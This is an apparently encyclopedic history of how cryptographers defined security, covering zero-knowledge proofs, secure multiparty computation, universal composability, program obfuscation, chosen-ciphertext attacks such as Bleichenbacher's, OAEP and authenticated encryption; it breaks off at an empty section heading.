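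Suppose V\* asks about G₁ whenever H has an edge between 1 and 2. In the three-point example, two of the three equally likely versions of H have that edge, so in a real conversation V\* asks about G₁ two-thirds of the time. The simulator guesses G₁ only half the time. But it keeps half of its attempts for each version of H, so the three versions remain equally likely in the rounds it records, and two-thirds of those rounds also contain a question about G₁.

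The simulator can produce a convincing conversation without knowing φ because it can take back H after hearing the question. A cheating prover cannot do this, and the real verifier is convinced because the prover had to commit to H first. A recording would convince nobody else, since anyone could have made it with the simulator.

### Learning nothing

A verifier could run the simulator without the prover and use its output to compute anything it can compute efficiently after the real conversation. If the results differed noticeably, that difference would distinguish the simulation from the real conversation.

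Goldwasser says that defining knowledge was "too hard", so she and her co-authors defined what it means to gain none. You gain no knowledge from a conversation if you can simulate it yourself, in which case, she says, "you might as well go home". Semantic security also compares what someone can do with and without the ciphertext. Goldreich (2019) writes in *Preface to Shafi & Silvio's book* that earlier attempts to define security had tried to list every property a system should have. A simulator makes the list unnecessary because it covers everything an attacker could efficiently obtain, including things the designers never thought of.

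The definition measures knowledge relative to computing power. Logicians had already developed theories in which people know every logical consequence of what they have been told. Under such a theory, nobody learns anything from a proof that two graphs are isomorphic, because the isomorphism already follows from the graphs. But a verifier with limited time can learn a great deal from the proof.

### Rejection and acceptance

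By Goldwasser's account, conferences rejected four versions of the paper between 1983 and 1985, starting with "Proofs with untrusted oracles", before the fifth was accepted. The title changed each time. In a note that Crépeau (1996) printed in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, Micali also says that conferences "systematically rejected" zero-knowledge proofs.

Goldreich, who worked with both of them, writes that most researchers did not understand the paper for three years. The 1985 conference that accepted it put it in a session on formal verification, which he takes as a sign that even the committee had misunderstood it. He blames the novelty of the ideas, not their presentation. But Goldwasser says the definitions improved from one submission to the next, so the rejected versions were not quite the same as the one the conference eventually accepted.

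Interest grew quickly after publication. In 1986 Manuel Blum gave a lecture on the subject at the International Congress of Mathematicians, titled *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*.

### Every statement in NP

The 1985 paper gave zero-knowledge proofs for only two kinds of statement, that a number is a square modulo n and that it is not. Nobody knew whether the definition would apply to much else. In 1986 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP covers all statements with a written proof that someone can check efficiently, such as that a sudoku has a solution.

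They needed a protocol for only one problem, whether someone can colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two points the same colour. This problem is NP-complete, so any statement in NP can be efficiently translated into a statement about colouring a graph.

The prover starts with a valid colouring and shuffles the three colours at random, so that red might become blue. It then locks the colour of each point in a separate box. The verifier picks an edge, the prover opens the boxes at its two ends, and the verifier checks that the colours differ. They repeat this many times, with a fresh shuffle each time. In each round, the verifier sees only two different colours chosen at random. But if the graph has no valid colouring, at least one edge must fail the check. With 100 edges, the verifier catches the prover at least 1 per cent of the time in each round, so the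 prover's chance of surviving 2,000 rounds is at most about two in a billion.

The prover can encrypt each colour instead of putting it in a box, using a scheme in which no ciphertext can stand for two different colours. It opens a ciphertext by revealing the randomness it used to encrypt that colour. The simulator guesses which edge the verifier will pick, gives its two ends different colours, and encrypts arbitrary colours for the rest of the graph. It rewinds the verifier and tries again until the guess is right, which takes about 100 attempts for 100 edges. The unopened ciphertexts contain an invalid colouring, but the encryption hides this from the verifier.

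This result made zero knowledge useful throughout cryptography. At each step of a protocol, a participant can prove that a message follows the rules without revealing the secrets used to produce it. A designer can therefore start with a protocol that is safe when everyone follows the rules, then add these proofs to enforce them. The result depends on a hardness assumption. Secure encryption of this kind can exist only if P ≠ NP, a question that remained open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

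### Perfect, statistical and computational zero knowledge

The simulator for graph isomorphism produces views with exactly the same distribution as the real ones, which makes the protocol perfect zero-knowledge. For three-colouring, the simulated and real distributions are quite different, but no efficient algorithm can tell them apart, so the protocol is computational zero-knowledge.

Statistical zero knowledge lies in between. It allows the distributions to differ, but so slightly that no one who sees a polynomial number of samples can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing time. Formally, the sum of |Pr[real view = v] − Pr[simulated view = v]| over all possible views v must be negligible. For example, suppose one source produces all n-bit strings equally often, while another never produces the all-zeros string and produces the all-ones string twice as often. The sum is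 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. For large n, an observer would almost certainly see neither string. The graph isomorphism protocol becomes statistical if its simulator has to give up after m failed attempts in a round, since the simulator then has a tiny probability of failing.

Statistical zero knowledge is probably too much to ask for all of NP. Lance Fortnow and others showed that if an NP-complete problem had such a proof, many classes of problems that complexity theorists believe to be different would be the same. Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau got around this by weakening soundness. If factoring is hard, every statement in NP has a perfect zero-knowledge "argument", which is sound only against efficient provers. If someone later breaks the encryption used in the three-colouring proof, an eavesdropper who kept a recording can read the secret colouring. With an argument, the secret stays safe,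 and a cheating prover gains nothing unless it can break the assumption during the conversation.

### Running protocols together

Goldwasser and colleagues wanted designers to be able to use a zero-knowledge proof inside a larger protocol, in place of a trusted person who vouches that a statement is true. They suggested judging a definition by whether people can use it to prove facts that intuitively must be true. For example, a zero-knowledge protocol should still be zero-knowledge when people repeat it, but this could not be proved from their 1985 definition.

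Several researchers soon suspected the problem, and Goldreich and Krawczyk proved it in 1990 with an artificial protocol in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*. The protocol uses a set S of random-looking strings that no efficient algorithm can find. The verifier sends a random string. If the string is in S, the prover reveals a secret that is hard to compute. Otherwise the prover sends a random member of S. In a single run, the verifier has almost no chance of sending a string in S, and the string it receives looks like random noise, which a simulator can easily produce. But in a second run the verifier can send that string back and get the secret.

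Researchers had already repaired the definition by then. In the 1989 version, the verifier may start with any additional string H, such as a record of earlier conversations. The simulator gets the same H and must produce a convincing view for every H. The artificial protocol fails this definition, because H could be a member of S. Goldreich and Yair Oren proved that protocols satisfying the stronger definition remain zero-knowledge when people run them one after another. Goldwasser and colleagues still wrote that "only time will tell" whether the definitions were right.

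Even the repaired definition does not guarantee that protocols remain zero-knowledge when they run at the same time. Goldreich and Krawczyk showed this with two protocols that use a collection of hidden sets, too many for H to contain a member of each. In the first protocol, the prover names a random set and reveals a secret if the verifier can send back a member of it. In the second, the verifier names a set and the prover sends a member. Each is zero-knowledge when run alone. If both run at once, the verifier can use the second protocol to get a member of the set the prover named in the first, then send it back to get the secret.

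These protocols are contrived, but ordinary ones can also be hard to simulate. To save time, a prover might carry out all m rounds of the graph isomorphism protocol together, sending m graphs and then receiving m questions. The simulator would have to guess all the questions correctly at once, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵐ. It cannot fix the wrong guesses one at a time either, because the verifier may change all its questions when any graph changes.

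All known simulators were "black-box", meaning they ran the verifier as a subroutine without examining its code. Goldreich and Krawczyk proved that a three-message proof with a negligible chance of error can have a black-box simulator only if an efficient algorithm can decide whether the statement is true without a prover. The same holds for proofs with any fixed number of messages in which the verifier sends only its coin tosses.

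This showed only that the standard method could not prove the parallel protocols safe, not that they leak anything. For three-colouring, the question stayed open until 2021, when Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum showed in *Fiat–Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes* that the parallel version is not zero-knowledge if a problem called learning with errors is hard.

Since no definition then known guaranteed safety in parallel, cryptographers redesigned the protocols. In some of the new ones, the verifier locks in its questions before it sees the prover's first message. The questions then stay the same when the simulator rewinds the verifier, so the simulator can learn them and prepare suitable answers. Under stronger hardness assumptions, five messages are enough for a zero-knowledge proof of any statement in NP.

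## 1986 to 2020: secure computation and the ideal world

A zero-knowledge proof protects one person's secret. In secure computation, several people want to compute a joint result from their secret inputs without showing those inputs to one another. Yao devised a general method for two people in 1986, and Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson devised one for any number in 1987.

Addition is a simple case. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have the numbers 20, 30 and 15, and want the total modulo 100. Alice splits 20 into three random numbers that add up to it modulo 100, such as 71, 4 and 45 (which make 120). She keeps the first, gives the second to Bob and gives the third to Carol. Bob splits 30 into 12, 88 and 30, Carol splits 15 into 50, 60 and 5, and they hand these out in the same order. Each person then adds up the three numbers they hold and announces the result modulo 100, which is 33 for Alice,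 52 for Bob and 80 for Carol. These add up to 165, or 65 modulo 100, which is the correct total.

If all three follow the rules, each learns only the total and what can be deduced from it. But Carol can cheat by speaking last. After hearing 33 and 52, she knows the total is 65, and she can announce 15 instead of 80 so that the others compute a total of 0.

The early papers explained only informally what a secure protocol should guarantee. In *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols*, Canetti (2000) points out that nobody had rigorously proved most of the published constructions secure. In 1998, Goldreich wrote out a detailed proof for the 1987 protocol.

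### Why a list of properties was not enough

In a sealed-bid auction, the obvious requirements are privacy (bidders learn only the result) and correctness (the highest bid wins). Suppose the bidders encrypt their bids bit by bit with Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, using the auctioneer's public key. Alice bids 10 dollars, which is 1010 in binary. Anyone can turn an encrypted 0 into an encrypted 1 by multiplying it by the public number y. Bob copies Alice's ciphertexts, multiplies the last one by y and submits the result as his own bid, which wins the auction at 1011, or 11 dollars.

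Bob knew nothing about Alice's bid until the auctioneer announced the result, and the highest bid won. The auction was private and correct, but Alice would not consider it secure, because Bob's bid could still depend on hers. A designer could also require bids to be independent of one another. But a bidder could still learn the result first and break off the auction before anyone else hears it, so the list of requirements would need another item.

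The items also depend on one another. Canetti, following Micali and Rogaway, gives the example of two people who want the exclusive-or of their bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Alice sends her bit to Bob, and Bob announces the answer. This breaks no secrecy, because each could work out the other's bit from the answer and their own anyway. The answer is also correct for whatever bit Bob claims to have used. But Bob can choose his bit after seeing Alice's, so he controls the answer. To rule this out, the definition of a correct answer must account for what Bob knew when he chose his input.

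### The real/ideal definition

Cryptographers defined security by comparing a protocol with an ideal world, in which everyone privately hands an input to a trusted party, who computes the results and hands them back. If the protocol is an auction, a dishonest bidder in the ideal world can still lie about his own bid and learn the result, but he cannot base his bid on Alice's because he never receives hers in any form. A protocol that matches the ideal world therefore prevents this attack, even if its designer never thought of it.

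Let π be a protocol for computing a function f of the inputs x = (x₁, …, xₙ). An adversary A controls some of the parties and may start with extra information z, such as records of earlier protocols. REAL(π, A, x, z) is the joint probability distribution of everything the honest parties output, together with whatever A outputs at the end. IDEAL(f, S, x, z) is the same for the ideal world, where an adversary S controls the same parties but deals only with the trusted party. The protocol π securely computes f if

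for every adversary A there is an adversary S, with a running time polynomial in A's, such that REAL(π, A, x, z) and IDEAL(f, S, x, z) are indistinguishable for all x and z.

In the addition protocol, suppose Carol follows the rules but tries to learn more than the total. The simulator, S, is given her input, 15, and gets the total, 65, from the trusted party. It picks random numbers for the shares she receives from Alice and Bob and for Alice's announcement, then chooses Bob's announcement so that the three announcements add up to 65. Carol's real view has exactly the same distribution as this simulated one, so she learns nothing beyond her own input and the total.

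No simulator can imitate the Carol who speaks last. In the real protocol, she can make the others get a total of 0, whatever their inputs. In the ideal world, she must choose her input before she learns the total, so she cannot control it. So the protocol is secure against a passive adversary, who only listens, but not against an active one.

The definition compares all the outputs jointly, and Canetti shows why with another small example. Alice is supposed to output a random bit, and Bob is supposed to learn nothing. In a bad protocol, she also sends the bit to Bob. A simulator could give Bob a random bit of its own, and his bit and Alice's output would each look right separately. Comparing them jointly reveals the leak, because the two bits always match in the real protocol but match only half the time in the simulation.

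The limit on the simulator's running time also matters. Suppose f(x, y) = g(x ⊕ y), where g is easy to compute and hard to invert, and two people compute f by telling each other x and y. A definition that allowed the simulator unlimited time would count this protocol as secure, because the simulator could invert g and work out x from y and the result, which an efficient simulator cannot do.

Designers sometimes have to weaken the ideal world. If half or more of the parties are dishonest, no protocol can in general stop them from quitting early, so the ideal adversary must be able to quit too. Rogaway describes this as a common pattern in cryptographic definitions, where the definition allows what is unavoidable and requires that the adversary can achieve nothing significant beyond it.

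### Rival versions

Between 1990 and 1992, several researchers published definitions based on this comparison. Goldwasser and Levin listed the adversary's inevitable privileges, such as changing the inputs of the parties it controls without knowing the others' inputs. They called a protocol robust if every adversary could be replaced by one that used only those privileges. Their definition hardly depends on which function the parties compute. Beaver defined when one protocol is at least as secure as another, and called a protocol secure if it is at least as secure as the ideal one.

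Micali and Rogaway used the ideal world only as motivation. They required that each party's input and output could be worked out from its messages, and that the simulator receive the results only after the messages had fixed the inputs. These conditions exclude some harmless protocols. For example, Alice can give Bob one bit by sending it over a private channel, but this protocol fails their definition because the simulator has to show Bob the bit before receiving it.

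Micali and Rogaway, like Beaver, also forbade the simulator to rewind the adversary. Researchers believed that a definition needed this rule to guarantee security under composition. But simulators for zero-knowledge proofs usually rely on rewinding, so the rule largely kept those proofs out of protocols that have to resist efficient adversaries. Canetti dropped the rule and still proved a composition theorem. His was the first definition for efficient adversaries shown to guarantee security under composition.

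The three definitions of secure encryption had turned out to be equivalent, but the definitions of secure computation were not, since the one-bit protocol satisfies Canetti's definition and fails Micali and Rogaway's. These definitions all used the comparison with a trusted party but stated it differently. Later researchers built on that comparison, so the field converged without an equivalence proof like the one for encryption.

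### Composition and the environment

Canetti's 2000 theorem lets a designer write a protocol that calls on a trusted party for some steps, then replace each call with a secure protocol for that step. The result is still secure, provided only one of these inner protocols runs at a time.

In his example of what can go wrong otherwise, Carol is to receive Bob's number, and Bob is to receive Alice's. All three first run a secure protocol that delivers Bob's number to Carol, and then Alice sends hers to Bob. Suppose the protocol takes several rounds but Alice's part ends after the first. If she sends her number before the protocol ends, a dishonest Bob can make the number Carol receives depend on hers.

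On the internet, nobody controls which protocols run at the same time. In *Universally Composable Security*, Canetti (2001) therefore added an algorithm called the environment, Z, which stands for everything outside the protocol, including other protocols and their users. Z chooses the inputs, reads the outputs and exchanges messages with the adversary throughout. He also let the trusted party keep records and deal with the parties repeatedly, and called it an ideal functionality, F. A protocol π securely realises F if

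for every efficient A there is an efficient S such that, for every efficient Z, Pr[Z outputs 1 with π and A] and Pr[Z outputs 1 with F and S] differ by at most a negligible amount.

The universal composition theorem covers any protocol ρ that uses copies of F, even many at once. If π securely realises F, then no environment can detect the difference when a run of π replaces every copy of F. For any one run of π, the other runs are part of the environment, and no environment can distinguish that run from F. A proof can therefore replace the copies one at a time, as in the hybrid argument for encryption.

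Pfitzmann and Waidner published a similar framework in 2001, though *Universally Composable Commitments*, by Canetti and Fischlin, describes its composition theorem as considerably weaker. Pfitzmann and Waidner later used their framework, with Backes, to link the branch of cryptography that treats encryption as a perfect black box, as automated protocol checkers do, with the branch that proves real implementations secure. Their paper *A Composable Cryptographic Library with Nested Operations* gives an idealised library that these checkers could use, along with a real implementation that is provably secure under active attacks.

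### The price of composition

A commitment is the digital version of a sealed envelope. The ideal functionality records a bit from the committer, notifies the receiver that it has done so, and reveals the bit when the committer asks. Cryptographers already had commitment protocols that met simpler definitions. But Canetti and Fischlin proved that no protocol between only a committer and a receiver can securely realise this functionality in the plain model, where the parties have no outside help.

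Suppose such a protocol existed, and consider a dishonest committer who only relays messages from the environment. The environment secretly picks a bit b and writes the messages an honest committer would send for b. In the ideal world, the simulator must give the functionality a bit at this stage, and if that bit isn't b, the environment will notice when the envelope is opened. Because the simulator cannot rewind the environment, it has to work out b from the messages alone. But then a dishonest receiver could run the same simulator on an honest committer's messages and learn the bit before the committer opens the envelope.

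The composition theorem extends this result to other tasks. If two people could carry out universally composable zero-knowledge proofs in the plain model, a committer could encrypt a bit, prove knowledge of what the ciphertext contains, and later reveal the bit and prove that it matches the ciphertext. This would give a universally composable commitment, so such zero-knowledge proofs are impossible too. In 2003 Canetti, Kushilevitz and Lindell proved similar results for large classes of two-party functions.

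Canetti and Fischlin got around the problem by assuming a trusted setup, in which everyone can read a common reference string that was drawn at random in a specified way. In the ideal world, the simulator chooses the string and can plant a secret in it.

In simplified form, the string σ is 4n random bits, and G is a pseudorandom generator that stretches n bits to 4n. To commit to 0, the committer picks a random seed r and sends G(r). To commit to 1, the committer sends G(r) ⊕ σ. The committer opens the commitment by revealing r. If σ is truly random, the chance that any commitment can be opened both ways is at most 2⁻²ⁿ. But the simulator can choose σ = G(r₀) ⊕ G(r₁) and send G(r₀), which equals G(r₁) ⊕ σ. It can then open the commitment as 0 with r₀ or as 1 with r₁, and no efficient observer can tell this σ from a random one. To read other people's commitments, the simulator uses a generator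 with a trapdoor that lets it recognise the outputs.

With such commitments, Canetti and Fischlin built zero-knowledge proofs that stay secure when several are run at the same time. But users have to trust whoever produced the string completely, since anyone who knows a secret planted in it can do what the simulator does. Each commitment to a bit also uses up part of the string, and their protocol with a reusable string relies on assumptions that may be stronger. Instead of relying on a string, the two parties can enlist helpers, as long as most of the participants are honest.

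Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004), in *New Notions of Security*, avoided trusted setup by changing the comparison to allow the environment and the adversary some computing power beyond polynomial time, which gives the simulator an advantage over a real attacker. The guarantee is weaker for some tasks because, as in the example of g(x ⊕ y), an attacker might gain something from the protocol that would take an impractical amount of computing to get in the ideal world.

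### Rogaway's doubts

In 2004 Rogaway called the work of Canetti and of Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner a particularly important advance. He thought cryptography was in a "crisis of complexity", because definitions and proofs for complicated tasks no longer convinced him, and he hoped general frameworks like these would help. But he found them long, complex and sometimes imprecise. He also thought definitions written directly for a task were often more intuitive, and he doubted the common assumption that ideal-world definitions were always stronger.

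The history of Canetti's framework supports the complaint about its complexity. He revised it in 2005, 2013 and 2018, and the 2018 version is about a hundred pages long. Canetti writes that its overall spirit is unchanged but many important details are different. Much of the length comes from letting programs and participants appear while a protocol is running. The 2018 version also includes a simplified model with a fixed set of participants. In 2015, Canetti, Cohen and Lindell had published a simpler variant for standard secure computation and shown how to carry its results over to the full framework, so a researcher with an ordinary task can avoid most of the complexity.

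Rogaway also objected that simulators do not always match an intuition. In zero knowledge, a simulator expresses the idea that the verifier could have produced the conversation alone. For commitments or key distribution, he thought it played a much more technical role. The impossibility proof gives him some support, because nobody who uses an envelope expects that an algorithm can read its contents from the outside. Still, the extra requirement helps protect against a dishonest receiver who makes a related commitment, much as Bob altered Alice's bid. Universally composable commitments prevent this whether the receiver uses the same protocol or a different one, while other commitment protocols may prevent it only when the receiver uses the same one.

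His last doubt was whether an ideal world captures everything people want. In an election, voters should not be able to prove how they voted, because then they could sell their votes or be threatened over them. An ideal world in which an honest counter adds up the votes does not obviously include this property. In 2015 Alwen and colleagues extended universal composability to cover it, but someone first had to notice that it was missing. Designers still have to think of what could go wrong, because they can leave something out of the ideal world too.

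### Program obfuscation

An obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) that behaves the same way but is unintelligible. Diffie and Hellman suggested in 1976 that obfuscation might yield public-key encryption. The owner of a secret key would publish an obfuscated program that encrypts with the key, and nobody could extract the key from the program.

In the natural ideal world, the user has P in a locked box and can only give it inputs and read the outputs. An obfuscator is a virtual black box if, for every efficient A, there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every program P,

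|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S outputs 1 when it can only query P]| is at most negligible.

A outputs a single bit because a definition that allowed arbitrary output would fail. Anyone who has O(P) can output O(P), but someone with only the box usually cannot write a program that does the same thing as P.

In 2001 Barak and six co-authors proved that even the one-bit version is impossible in general. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) builds the proof around two programs that contain the same long random strings, α and β. Program C returns β on input α and 0 on any other input. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the answer is β. Anyone with a working copy of C, however scrambled, can give it to D and get 1. Someone who can only query C and D has almost no chance of finding α and has no copy of C to give to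 D, so they cannot tell C from a program that always returns 0. The paper then combines these ideas in a single program whose source code anyone can recover from any working copy.

Barak and colleagues admitted that the example was somewhat contrived, but they also built encryption and signature schemes that are secure by the usual definitions yet reveal their keys to anyone who has a program that encrypts or signs with them. They concluded that the virtual black box was "inherently flawed" as a goal for general-purpose obfuscators. Cryptographers had kept the ideal commitment and added trusted setup, but they replaced the definition for general obfuscation.

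Barak and colleagues suggested two weaker definitions. One of them, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai give an example in *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (2022). The formula (x + y)¹⁶ − (x − y)¹⁶ can also be written as a sum of eight terms, and after obfuscation, nobody could tell which version the programmer had written.

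This kind of obfuscation hides only the choice between equivalent programs, so if every program for a task reveals a secret, the obfuscated one may reveal it too. In 2013 Sahai and Waters still found ways to use it, including one that achieves Diffie and Hellman's original aim. The secret key is K, and F_K is a function whose values look random to anyone without K. The public key is an obfuscated program that contains K. To encrypt a message m, the sender gives the program m and a random n-bit seed r. The program computes t = G(r), where G is a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed, and returns t and F_K(t) ⊕ m. The recipient uses K to compute F_K(t) and recover m.

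The proof first replaces t in the ciphertext with a truly random string, a change no efficient eavesdropper would notice. This string is an output of G with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the public program almost certainly never computes F_K at t. The proof can therefore replace K in the program with a punctured key, which works everywhere except at t. The program still gives the same output on every input, so after obfuscation the eavesdropper cannot detect the change. The punctured key reveals nothing about F_K(t), so F_K(t) hides m like a one-time pad.

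Other researchers used indistinguishability obfuscation to build many tools they could not build any other way. Its success made the older definition, virtual black box, look even less attainable. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) showed that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all programs, a form of virtual black box is impossible for every family of pseudorandom functions, not only for contrived examples.

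Nobody yet knew whether indistinguishability obfuscation existed. The first candidate, also from 2013, relied on a new tool called multilinear maps, and for several years researchers broke such constructions, repaired them and broke them again. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) built an obfuscator that is secure under four assumptions, which they later reduced to three. The first is that random linear codes over large number systems are hard to decode when some entries contain errors. The second is that a pseudorandom generator can be secure even if each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. The third is that a certain problem in groups built from elliptic curves is hard. Cryptographers had studied all three for other purposes, though the construction needs strong versions of them.

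As of 2022, the construction was too complex for practical use, and a quantum computer could break it. Programmers who wanted to hide code still relied on informal methods. Jain and colleagues report that all 97 entries in a 2021 contest to test such methods were broken before the contest ended.

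## 1990 to 2026: stronger adversaries and the move into standards

Semantic security protects only against eavesdroppers. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme gives no protection against an adversary who can also get the recipient to decrypt ciphertexts.

In the earlier example with n = 77, the ciphertext 24 encrypts a 1. An attacker who intercepts it can multiply it by any square, such as 4, without changing the hidden bit. This gives 96, which is 19 modulo 77. The recipient has never seen 19 and has no reason to refuse to decrypt it, but doing so reveals the bit that the sender wanted to hide.

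Rabin's scheme does even worse, because a recipient who decrypts on request computes square roots modulo n. Rabin's proof shows how to use those roots to factor n, and the factors are the secret key.

### Two chosen-ciphertext attacks

In 1990 Moni Naor and Moti Yung wrote a definition in which the adversary can use the recipient's decryption algorithm for a while. Cryptographers nicknamed this the lunchtime attack, after an intruder who uses a colleague's computer over lunch and later tries to read the colleague's new messages. In 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon let the adversary keep its access. Both definitions extend the indistinguishability game:

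1. The adversary receives the public key, submits any ciphertexts it likes and receives their decryptions.
2. It chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. A fair coin decides which one to encrypt, and the adversary receives the ciphertext c\*.
3. In the lunchtime attack, it gets no more decryptions. In the adaptive attack, it can go on submitting any ciphertext except c\* itself.
4. It guesses which message c\* contains.

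A scheme is secure against either attack if every efficient adversary guesses right with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount. Turning 24 into 19 is an adaptive attack, because the attacker must see the ciphertext before altering it.

Naor and Yung met their definition by having the sender encrypt the message under two public keys and attach a non-interactive zero-knowledge proof that both ciphertexts contain the same message. Either secret key is enough to decrypt. In the security proof, the reduction holds one secret key, which lets it answer the adversary's decryption requests, and uses the adversary to attack the encryption under the other key.

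Rackoff and Simon had the sender prove that they knew the message. An adversary who can give that proof already knows what the decryption would reveal. Their scheme required each sender to register a key with a trusted authority. Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Naor removed that requirement the same year. All these designs were far too slow for practical use.

### Altering a message without reading it

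Dolev, Dwork and Naor also wanted to stop attackers from changing an encrypted message in a predictable way without decrypting it. Suppose a payment order contains the amount 1, written in binary as 0001, and the sender encrypts it with the one-time pad 1011 to get 1010. An attacker who knows where the amount is can flip the first bit, giving 0010. The bank decrypts this to 1001 and pays 9. The one-time pad has perfect secrecy, so the attacker learns nothing about the amount but can still change it.

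They called an encryption scheme non-malleable if a ciphertext does not help anyone produce a different ciphertext of a related message. Let R be any efficiently checkable relation between messages, such as "differs only in the first bit". For every efficient adversary A, there must be an efficient B such that

Pr[R(m, m′) when A has seen c] − Pr[R(m, m′) when B has not] is at most negligible,

where c is an encryption of m, and m′ is the message inside the new ciphertext that A or B produces.

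This left cryptographers with two goals, indistinguishability and non-malleability, and three kinds of attack: those without decryptions, lunchtime attacks and adaptive attacks. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) compared the six resulting definitions. For each pair, it proved either that one implies the other or that some scheme satisfies one but not the other.

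Non-malleability implies indistinguishability under any given attack, because an adversary that can tell what a ciphertext contains can encrypt a related message. The converse also holds under the adaptive attack. An adversary that can turn c\* into an encryption of a related message can submit the new ciphertext for decryption, since the rules forbid only c\*. The result shows which message c\* contains.

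Under the weaker attacks, the two goals are not equivalent. If a scheme resists lunchtime attacks, it still does after a bit that the recipient ignores is added to the end of every ciphertext. But anyone can flip that bit to get a new ciphertext of the same message, so the new scheme is malleable. Conversely, a scheme can be non-malleable when the adversary gets no decryptions, yet fail against a lunchtime attack. Suppose the decryption algorithm of such a scheme is changed to return a secret string v when given a public string u, and the whole secret key when given v. A lunchtime attacker needs only two requests to get the key, but an attacker who cannot request decryptions never learns v.

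Two ideas of what encryption should do had again led to the same definition, and adaptive chosen-ciphertext security became the usual target. It is slightly too strict, because a scheme fails it if decryption ignores even one bit of the ciphertext, though flipping that bit seems to harm nobody. In 2003 Canetti, Krawczyk and Nielsen published a relaxed version that permits such changes, but standards have mostly kept the strict one.

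### A million messages to a web server

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that a server could reveal enough for a chosen-ciphertext attack just by reporting errors. In such an attack, the adversary submits ciphertexts of its choice for decryption and learns from the responses. Goldreich (2006) recalls in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that people once considered unrestricted attacks of this kind contrived.

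SSL, the protocol that then protected web traffic, used RSA with a format called PKCS #1 version 1.5. The browser put a secret into a block that began with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by random padding, and encrypted the block. If a decrypted block did not begin that way, many servers replied with an error message.

The attacker records a ciphertext c = mˢ mod n, chooses a number r and sends the server c × rˢ mod n, which is an encryption of m × r. The server usually reports an error, because with a 1,024-bit key only about one random number in 32,000 to 65,000 starts with the right two bytes. When it reports no error, the attacker knows that m × r mod n lies in a narrow range, which rules out most values of m. By trying more values of r, the attacker can recover m with about a million messages to the server, without factoring n or finding any weakness in RSA itself.

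The definition of chosen-ciphertext security lets the adversary obtain full decryptions of ciphertexts it chooses, which had looked too generous. Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on SSL needed only one bit per request, which servers leaked through an error message when the decrypted text was badly padded. Programmers responded by hiding the error message, but this was hard to get right. In 2017, Böck, Somorovsky and Young found variants of the same weakness on sites that included Facebook and PayPal.

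### OAEP and the gap in its proof

Bellare and Rogaway had published a better format in 1994, called optimal asymmetric encryption padding, or OAEP. The sender adds a string of zeros to the message m, picks a random string r and computes

X = (m followed by zeros) ⊕ G(r) and Y = r ⊕ H(X),

then encrypts X and Y together with RSA. G and H are public hash functions, which turn any input into a random-looking string. The recipient recovers r as Y ⊕ H(X), uses it to unmask the message, and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing. Any change to X or Y should scramble r, and with it the zeros. RSA Laboratories adopted OAEP in version 2 of PKCS #1 in 1998, a few months after Bleichenbacher's attack.

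Bellare and Rogaway's proof was meant to work for any one-to-one trapdoor function, and people took it to cover adaptive attacks. In 2001 Victor Shoup found that it did not. He considered a hypothetical trapdoor function that leaves X visible and hides only Y, but lets anyone flip chosen bits of Y. An attacker flips one bit of the message part of X to get X′, and then changes Y by H(X) ⊕ H(X′). The two changes cancel, so the recipient computes the same r, finds the zeros in place, and accepts a message with one bit flipped. Nobody knows whether such a function exists, but Shoup showed that no proof of the usual kind could rule out the attack.

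RSA does not seem to allow this trick. Later in 2001 Fujisaki, Okamoto, Pointcheval and Stern proved that OAEP with RSA does resist adaptive attacks, though their bound was looser and the proof relied on a different reason from the one the standard's designers had given.

That year James Manger also showed how a programmer could lose the protection. The definition allows the adversary to learn that decryption failed, but not why. If a server gives one error when the decrypted number is too large and another when the zeros are missing, it reveals the reason, and an attacker can decrypt a message with about a thousand requests.

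### Authenticated encryption

Public-key encryption is slow, so computers mostly use it to agree on a short shared key, then encrypt everything else with that key. This traffic should be private and authentic, so that outsiders can't read or forge it. Engineers had pursued this combined goal, called authenticated encryption, for decades, but nobody defined it until about 2000. Rogaway thinks the main reason for the delay was that nobody noticed there was anything to define. Cryptographers already had definitions for private encryption and for message authentication codes, which are short tags used to check that a message is genuine, and they assumed that people who wanted both properties could use both tools.

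Some ways of combining the tools are insecure. If the sender encrypts a message and attaches a tag computed from the message itself, an eavesdropper may be able to tell from matching tags that the sender has repeated a message. In 2000 Bellare and Chanathip Namprempre proved that encrypting the message and then computing the tag from the ciphertext is safe if each tool is secure on its own. SSL and SSH, two of the most widely used protocols, combined the tools in other ways.

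In Rogaway's version of the definition, the sender supplies a nonce with each message. A nonce is a value, such as a counter, that must never repeat. The adversary can choose messages and nonces and see the resulting ciphertexts. It breaks the scheme's privacy if it can distinguish the ciphertexts from random strings of the same length, and it breaks the scheme's authenticity if it can produce a new ciphertext that the recipient accepts.

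Charanjit Jutla designed a scheme that provided both privacy and authenticity with little more computation than privacy alone requires. The US National Security Agency then released an efficient scheme, dual counter mode, through the standards agency NIST. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and Donescu, Gligor and Wagner also broke it right away. Rogaway's explanation is that the attackers knew the formal definition and the NSA's designers did not. An attacker who knows exactly what counts as a successful attack can look for one that the definition's rules allow. In Rogaway's experience, the first person to define a complicated goal usually goes on to break all the existing protocols for it.

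### Adoption in standards

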